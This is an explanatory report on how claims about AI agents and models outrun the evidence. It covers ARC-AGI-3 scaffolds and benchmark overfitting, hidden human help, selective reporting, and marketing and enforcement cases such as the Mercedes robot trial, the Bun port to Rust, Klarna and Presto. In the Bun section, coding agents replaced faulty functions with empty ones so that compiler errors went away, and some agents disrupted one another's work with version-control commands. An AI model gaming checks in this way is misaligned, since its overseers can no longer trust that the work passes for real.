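STeP's developers put their knowledge of the tasks into code. Developers can also put such knowledge into the model itself by training it on similar tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this makes skill a poor measure of intelligence. A system's skill at a task depends on the knowledge its developers built in, how much it has practiced, and how well it uses both to handle new situations. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, even a system that handles new situations badly can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

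A program's win rate at a new card game doesn't show how quickly it can adapt to different rules. Two programs might each win 90% of their games, one after practicing 50 games and the other after 50 million. If someone changes the rules, the first will probably be playing well again by that evening, while the second may need millions more games.

Skill gained through targeted training is real, and the second program does win its games. If a customer only needs the kinds of tasks the model practiced, it hardly matters how the model learned them. In the inflation formula, targeted training raises T, the success rate in the tested domain, but it raises R, the rate in the rest of the claimed domain, only as far as the practice transfers. Outsiders usually don't know what a model practiced on, so they can't tell how much of a high T will carry over to the rest of the claimed domain.

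Language models have made it easier to practice for a specific benchmark. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that a hidden test puzzle will closely resemble some that the model has practiced. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of colored-grid puzzles.

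The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. These are the benchmark's color codes, which the prompt had not mentioned. The model had clearly seen ARC puzzles in training. But some of the puzzles have been public since 2019, so this is weak evidence that anyone trained it on millions of imitations.

### ARC-AGI-3

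In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an agent must play without being told the rules or how to win. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colors, and it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and they checked that the games were not too similar. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

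Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If a strong human player needed h actions to finish a level the first time they saw it and the agent needed a, the agent's score for the level is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the agent won 30% of the games. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

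The foundation wanted to discount two kinds of overfitting, which here means preparation that raises a score without making the system better at other things. Task-specific overfitting occurs when an agent's builders know the public games and then test it on them. The foundation released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, though it cannot play. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training on many imitations or by writing strategies for such games into the scaffold. The replay program would fail on private games, but an agent that has practiced on good imitations may do well on them and still be no better at anything else.

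For this reason the official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for the benchmark. At launch, each model got no tools and the same short prompt, which said that it was playing a game and should win. The rule is much easier to enforce for scaffolds than for training, because the foundation runs the scaffold itself but can't inspect a company's training data. ARC Prize's testing policy relies partly on revenue, requiring commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month. The idea is that companies with many paying customers have to make their models good at more than one benchmark.

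The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's initial low score to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both settings are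 standard in OpenAI's own products.

Chollet accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the memory features each company designed for its own models.

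| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter. The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to use adapter scores, lists it at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 at 100%.

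The best official score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, with general-purpose scaffolds. These models can learn an unfamiliar game of this type very efficiently. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. But it isn't clear how much of the progress came from practice on similar games. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor. If the companies trained on imitations of the games, the scores are weaker evidence of how the models would handle an unfamiliar task of another kind. ARC Prize doesn't claim the result amounts to general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

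### Tailored scaffolds on unfamiliar games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on all 25. With a Duke University scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The foundation concludes that the gains from such scaffolds on games their builders have seen do not carry over to unseen games.

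These two results are weaker evidence for that than they look. Neither game is among the three that the foundation lists as known to the builders, so the scaffold worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. BP35 is also harder for people than TR87: 2 of 14 testers solved BP35 and 6 of 12 solved TR87, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It would be better to compare the average gain on the three familiar games with the average on the other 22.

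Some scaffolds do help on many games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists a scaffold by Fox, Wang and colleagues, apparently the Duke one, at 50.2% across the public games. This scaffold lets the agent search a game's record and analyze it with short Python programs, which could be useful in almost any game.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the agent writes a program that predicts what each move will do, checks it against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. The scaffold contains no hints about particular games. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% on the public games and fully solved 15 of the 25. The same model had scored 0.4% on private games with the official scaffold. The two sets differ in difficulty, although ARC Prize calls the public games easier in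 its paper and harder in its testing policy. This difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores on the two sets were much closer, at 13.3% and 7.8%.

Systems built for the competition also did well on games their builders had never seen. The winner scored 72.6% on the private games. A system from Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules a few moves at a time and record in files which guesses held up.

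All of these scaffolds are purpose-built, but they contain very different amounts of knowledge about the test. STeP's profile rule is a fact about one website, whereas "Write down the rules you have worked out and check them" is good advice for any game of this sort, and probably for some other work. A buyer can learn little about whether an agent will work elsewhere just from knowing that it was tailored, and should therefore find out what its builders wrote into it.

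### People who help during a run

Human help can raise an agent's reported success rate in several ways at once. Suppose an agent handles 100 supplier invoices and pays 64 correctly on its own. It gets stuck on another 15, and a remote operator finishes them. On 9 more it proposes a wrong payment, a clerk rejects it, and the agent gets it right on the second attempt. The last 12 go wrong and nobody notices. The company can truthfully report that its system handled 88% of the invoices correctly. Without the operator and the clerk, the figure would be 64%, and 9 more wrong payments would have gone out.

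The operator supplied skill that the agent lacked. The clerk only had to recognize mistakes, which is often easier than doing the job, but one who approved everything without reading it would not have prevented any of the wrong payments. A customer with fewer or less careful staff would get a lower success rate from the same agent. Regulators have penalized some companies for hiding such labor.

A retry helps only if a person or program can detect that the first attempt went badly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran each game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but it depends on the benchmark's score, which compares the agent's moves with those of human players. An agent paying invoices has no such score, so a person would have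 to check its work to know which invoices to rerun.

The best data on how often people step in come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Its survey of people who build agents, run between July and October 2025, received 86 responses about systems in real use or pilot trials. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. For 74% of the systems, developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

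Success over such short stretches doesn't show that an agent could work alone for long. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A company whose staff check the work every 10 steps might see few failures and not know how the agent would do over 100 steps without those checks.

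The survey also doesn't show what the agents were capable of, because companies deliberately kept their runs short, valuing control and reliability more than autonomy. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through agent-building events and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so companies may now let them run longer.

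Testing an agent without human help can make it look less useful than it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised the success rate of GPT-4, now an old model, from 0% to over 86% on difficult programming problems. The higher figure is more relevant to a programmer who would be reading the code anyway, while the 0% is more relevant to a company that wants to run the agent overnight with nobody watching.

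### What a customer is buying

Customers rarely buy a bare model. An airline that wants to automate refunds has little reason to care whether the ability comes from the model, a hand-written rule or a clerk, as long as the right passengers get their money at a reasonable cost. On this view, tailoring a system to its task is good engineering, and a test that forbids it measures something customers rarely use.

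This is largely right for products, and Hong and colleagues provide evidence for it. On a newer version of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security rule from 52% to 20%. An airline could hardly accept even the lower rate. The researchers then wrote many of the rules into the software around the model, so that the software would, for instance, refuse to cancel a flight the passenger had already taken. This eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

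A check for flights already taken is as specific to its domain as STeP's profile rule, and the airline is right to want it. If the finished product then handles 90% of refund requests correctly, the airline can report that figure, provided it mentions any staff who approve the payments. The figure doesn't show that the underlying model is 90% reliable at customer service, because a hotel that bought the same model would start without the airline's rules, tools and clerks. A claim about the model in general needs other evidence, such as results from one unchanged agent across many environments.

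Buyers can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a test designed to compare models. Kapoor and colleagues cite NovelQA, which tests how well models answer questions about whole novels. It asks all the questions about a book at once, but real readers ask them one at a time, so a model that reads the entire novel has to process it again for each question. A system that looks up only the relevant passages was about equally accurate. It cost less than a twentieth as much in realistic use, but appeared to cost only half as much under NovelQA's conditions.

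A product's success can depend so much on its specific components that switching to a better model makes it worse. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts, scaffolds and tests to one model's behavior. Switching to a newer model could break the agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one.

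## Product claims and reports from deployment

Buyers usually hear about an agent through an announcement, a news story or the product's name, all of which are too short to describe every condition of a test. A true result can therefore turn into a broad claim without anyone writing a false sentence.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as improving "dexterity, reliability, and safety for real-world environments". Its best-known result is a 96% success rate in a trial where a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets at two Mercedes-Benz plants. The headline of a report on the trade site Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), includes the success rate and the carmaker but omits the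 bracket-sorting task. The article doesn't mention that the project was a proof of concept until well into the text. The title of a Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), is broader still, giving the robot a 96% success rate at "getting work done".

Other headlines also overstate the work they describe. Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* is about robots that Mercedes was testing on jobs such as carrying components. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* is about a software project that, by its lead engineer's count, covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. The million is roughly the number of lines the new version added.

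Companies themselves broaden claims about a product when they describe where it is heading. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) called the previous model a "milestone on the path toward solving AGI in the physical world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can. The same announcement said that the robots still had to become faster and more precise, and that only early-access partners could use the movement models. The goal is easier to remember than these limits, though a careful reader can distinguish it from what the company has achieved.

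### Which deployments get reported

Companies also choose which deployments to write about. Suppose a vendor sells the same support agent to ten firms of equal size. The agent resolves 90% of tickets at three of them, 60% at four and 30% at the other three, so the average is 60%. The vendor writes a case study about one of the firms at 90%. If the three firms at 30% then cancel, the average among the remaining customers rises to 73%. The vendor can then report a 13-point improvement the next year, although the agent hasn't changed.

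Luck further inflates the best site's result. If the agent's true success rate were 60% at all ten firms and each firm ran a 50-task pilot, the best pilot would score about 71% on average.

US rules require makers of automated cars to report crashes wherever they happen, so they have less room to choose which results to disclose. Sellers of office agents generally have no duty to list the pilot projects that customers abandoned. Some of those customers will have left over the price or for other reasons unrelated to the agent, but outsiders can't check the reasons either.

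### Two strong results from 2026

The Mercedes trial and the software project are both impressive, and a reader can reconstruct most of the five parts of each claim.

| Part of the claim | Car parts at Mercedes-Benz | Bun's move to a new language |
|---|---|---|
| System | Two Gemini models on an Apollo 2 humanoid, after a few weeks of extra training | Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model, in workflows made for the job |
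| Tasks | Pick metal brackets from bins and place them in the order the line needs | Translate an existing program and keep its behavior the same |
| Environment | Production lines in use at two plants | One codebase with a very large set of tests |
| Tools and human help | Robot worked autonomously | One expert planned, watched and corrected the work |
| Standard | 96% success, with no number of attempts given | All existing tests passed, and the expert accepted the code |

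### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the task. At Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the cars would need them, a task called kitting. The Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

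This was a good place to start because metal brackets don't fold or tear, and the production plan determines which one comes next. Apptronik, which makes the robot, also had time to prepare. According to 智东西, its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance markedly. Mercedes's production chief, Jörg Burzer, said in WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* that it was important to pick the right tasks, meaning repetitive and hazardous ones.

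The same model's results on other tasks vary widely. In Google DeepMind's laboratory tests, as 智东西 reports them, it served pastries with tongs in 100% of attempts, closed a toolbox lid in 93%, hung up a cardigan in 62%, swept litter into a dustpan in 52% and folded trousers in 40%. These five tasks are not a random sample of the more than 200 that Google DeepMind tested, so averaging them would not give the model's overall success rate. But they show that nobody should expect 96% success on every task a robot can do with its hands.

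The company's figures for improvement are also easy to misread because they are relative. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, but a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. The starting point is unclear too. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the July model at 32% on a dustpan task, while the November comparison lists the older model at 0% on a dustpan task. Either the task or the baseline model must have changed.

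凤凰网科技 points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts in the factory trial, how long the task took or the speed of the line. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

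The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on what counts as one success. If it is the rate per bracket and a container holds ten, only about 66% of containers would be entirely correct, assuming errors are independent. If it is the rate per container, the robot is far more accurate. One commenter quoted by 智东西 pointed out that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

The trial shows that the robot can do a real factory job outside the laboratory. Cardenas said that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. For a manufacturer that needs brackets sorted, this is much better evidence than any laboratory score. But it provides little evidence about whether the robot could bolt a bracket to a car, or what it would do if someone had filled a bin with the wrong part.

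### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in a language called Zig, and was tired of crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. (A compiler translates code into a form the computer can execute.)

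In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all of Bun to Rust in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so he was testing his employer's model. He estimates the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

The old program made this a favorable domain. Deciding what software should do is normally a large part of writing it, but here the agents started from 1,448 Zig files that already did the right thing. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation of each file with as few changes in behavior as possible. He had also split the work so that dozens of agents could do it at once.

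The agents could also check their work automatically. After the first translation, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. On Linux alone, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he did not skip or delete any tests.

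Sumner played a large part himself. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the agents' instructions. Early on, some agents disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, agents assigned to fix compiler errors replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". A company without an engineer like Sumner would probably not get the same result from the same model.

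The 1.4 million checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches for METR required more than passing tests. Bun's maintainer did merge the Rust version, and people use it. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June and starts 10% faster on Linux. Bun 1.4.0, the first release in Rust, fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. However, it was still available only as a preview when Sumner published his account in July, eight weeks after the merge.

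One expert with agents and a large budget can now translate a big, thoroughly tested program in less than two weeks, which would have taken a small team a year. But a bank with a forty-year-old payment system and few tests would first have to find out what its program is supposed to do, and we can't estimate from the Bun project how long agents would need for that.

### Devin and Klarna

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced a coding agent called Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Its main evidence was that Devin had fixed 79 of 570 software issues from SWE-bench, or 13.9%, when the best earlier result was about 2%. The following January, researchers at the AI company Answer.AI reported on a month of using Devin for their own work. Of 20 tasks, Devin failed 14, completed three, and had inconclusive results on three. The researchers could not find a pattern that predicted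 which tasks would work.

Three out of 20 is 15%, close to the benchmark score. Twenty tasks are far too few for a precise comparison, and they were a different kind of work. Still, the score in Cognition's announcement seems to have been a fairer guide than the job title, because people who hire a software engineer expect much more than one finished task in seven.

Cognition later described Devin more narrowly, even though the product had improved a lot. In a November 2025 review, the company wrote that Devin did best with clear requirements and verifiable results, and could not handle an ambiguous project from start to finish as a senior engineer could. It also said that customers were merging 67% of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34% a year earlier.

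Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a similar claim about customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers got their problems solved in under two minutes, down from 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person.

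Klarna kept the assistant, however. It replied that AI was still handling two thirds of inquiries, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Both accounts can be true, because "the work of 700 agents" measures volume. If the assistant mostly took the simpler chats, its two-minute average partly reflects easy questions, and the remaining third could need far more than a third of the staff's time. The announcement therefore did not show that Klarna no longer needed people.

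### Presto, DoNotPay and Tesla

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) announced that it had settled charges against Presto Automation for misleading statements about Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto made the statements between November 2021 and May 2023, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). For part of that time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had deployed, and Presto did not disclose this.

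Presto then introduced its own technology and reported a very high rate of orders completed "without human intervention". The SEC found that this meant only without help from restaurant staff. Workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders taken with that technology. Suppose restaurant staff step in on 5 of 100 orders and remote workers handle another 70. The company could report a rate of 95%, although the software took only 25 orders by itself.

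Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) reports that one charge against Presto fell under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers material misstatements in the sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the SEC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Presto accepted an order to stop such violations but paid no penalty, according to Perera's *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (2025). By then Presto had left Nasdaq. A group of investors bought its assets and continued the business privately as Presto Phoenix (Presto, 2025).

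DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which produced legal documents and advice. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not retained lawyers to check its output. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that the service could substitute for a professional. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability and said that the complaint concerned services it had long since discontinued and a few hundred customers.

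The FTC requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would accept. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. The rule also covers implied claims, so a company is responsible for what reasonable customers would take its words to mean. It therefore needs evidence for the claimed domain, and a good score in a smaller tested domain may not be enough. If Google DeepMind advertised a "96% reliable robot worker", for example, the bracket trial alone would be weak support.

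A product's name can also imply a claim. California's DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both systems require a driver to supervise the car at all times. State law forbids carmakers and dealers from making statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. Tesla argued in its defense that it had clearly told drivers they had to stay attentive.

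In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing first. Tesla responded that no customer had complained. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would avoid the suspension. Tesla went to court that month to overturn the finding of false advertising.

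The three cases placed few restrictions on the products themselves. Presto's successor could keep using remote workers and Tesla could keep selling driver assistance, as long as neither company misled customers or investors about what it was selling.

### The case for starting narrow

Companies have good reasons to launch agents in narrow domains. Mistakes do less harm when a robot sorts brackets in two plants than when it works everywhere, and engineers can learn from them before adding harder jobs. Michael Nikolaides of BMW Group, which also tests humanoid robots, describes pilot projects as a way to test and develop the technology under real industrial conditions. A company that waited for a general robot before deploying any would learn much more slowly.

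A narrow launch can also be the first step in a plan to widen the domain. When Mercedes and Apptronik announced their partnership in March 2024, Apptronik compared its robot to the iPhone, which came with a few applications and let other companies add more (RoboticsTomorrow, 2024). Some of that widening has been fast. Google DeepMind's robots served pastries with tongs in 5% of attempts with the older model and 100% with Gemini Robotics 2.5. Google DeepMind also said in July that its smaller model could adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Waymo added freeways to its driverless service after years on city streets, though California later barred its driverless cars from freeways.

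A claim that looks too broad today may therefore be accurate in a year or two. A reader who dismissed Devin for good in January 2025 would have missed a large improvement. But a new skill can take much longer to get from the laboratory to a product. Thirty-two months after Mercedes and Apptronik announced their partnership, the bracket sorting was still a proof of concept.

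## When success in one domain does predict success in others

A narrow result can be evidence of ability outside its domain. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others too. An agent could pass 180 office requests and fail nearly everything else if its builders wrote a procedure for each form, but leading models are rarely that one-sided.

### The general factor in AI abilities

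Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that influences performance on every test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many there are. It therefore differs from breadth, since a group of models could have strongly correlated scores and all be bad at most tasks. Krakauer treated benchmarks as tests and models as test-takers, and found strong positive correlations in data on 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

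Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then subtract each benchmark's average so that only the differences between models remain. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of those differences as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left. If the first component captures a large share of the differences and gives every benchmark a positive weight, it is a general factor.

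The size of the first component depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If k benchmarks have equal variance and each pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 15 benchmarks and r at 0.73, the share is about 75%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be about 7%.

Epoch AI compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks and found a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

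Published estimates of how much variance the first component explains differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

These figures depend partly on the range of models included. If children aged 5 to 15 take a spelling test and an arithmetic test, their scores will correlate strongly because older children do better on both. The correlation will be weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its data, where METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to late 2025. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and the correlation among those models may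 be well below 0.73.

### Why correlation does not give the level of success

Suppose three agents score 60%, 75% and 90% on a coding test and 10%, 20% and 30% on a test of management tasks. The scores are perfectly correlated, and the agent that does best at coding also does best at management. It still fails 70% of the management tasks. A correlation across agents can help predict how they will rank in a new domain, but not whether their scores there will be high or low.

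The same limit is built into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. If A is a model's ability, D a benchmark's difficulty and s how steeply scores rise with ability, the expected score is

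1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has an ability of 150. With s at 0.1, a model at 160 has an expected score of 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 12% on one of difficulty 180. GPT-5's expected scores are 50% and 5%. Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but predicting a score on either one requires its difficulty, D, which comes from testing models on that benchmark. The index therefore can't provide a difficulty for work that nobody has turned into a test.

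In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

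Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict a model's score on a benchmark by starting from the average score on that benchmark, adjusting it for the model's overall strength, and then correcting for how well the model suits the benchmark. This requires other models' scores on the same benchmark, and they kept only benchmarks with results from at least eight models. When such results exist, a model's scores on other benchmarks are good evidence of how high it will score. The method can't be used for an untested domain because there is no average to start from.

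The method also predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only older models as a guide. Its median error was 9.2 points when given one of a new model's scores and 4.8 points when given five. The second figure somewhat understates the error because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error.

### One ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

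The two possibilities differ most in domains that developers have neglected, such as running a sales team. If one ability drives performance in every domain, a model that gets better at mathematics and coding should also get better at running a sales team. If developers have to work on each ability separately, the model should improve at that job only after someone funds the training for it.

Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models took the top five places, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component, which separates coding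 and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models have seen. Until someone does this, the general factor is better evidence about the kinds of work developers already train for than about other kinds.

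### One unchanged agent in many environments

A high score may also come from a scaffold written for one benchmark, so it helps to run the same agent, unchanged, in several environments. Bandel and colleagues did this in the Exgentic project with five agent designs, five models and six benchmarks. They used software to translate between the agents and each benchmark, and did not customize any agent to help it solve the tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent's design did in the comparison of closed-source models. The design still mattered for any given model.

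Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on a larger scale in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two scaffolds. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was about five times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. This favors generalization, because a customer can use the same model in a new domain even if the scaffold has to change.

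One shared factor also explained most of the variation in these scores. But the eight models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to the leading models of early 2026, and such a wide range strengthens any correlation. Some specialized benchmarks, including FinanceAgent (financial analysis) and LabBench (biology research), were hard to predict from the others. A general ranking is therefore less useful to a buyer in such a field.

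Rodionov's October 2026 study shows how far one agent's results can differ between environments. The agent used OpenAI's Codex, a general coding tool, with the same code, prompts and tools throughout. It played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, navigated grid mazes with keys, rivers and pits in AGI Maze, and did practical command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model and reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
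|---|---|---|---|
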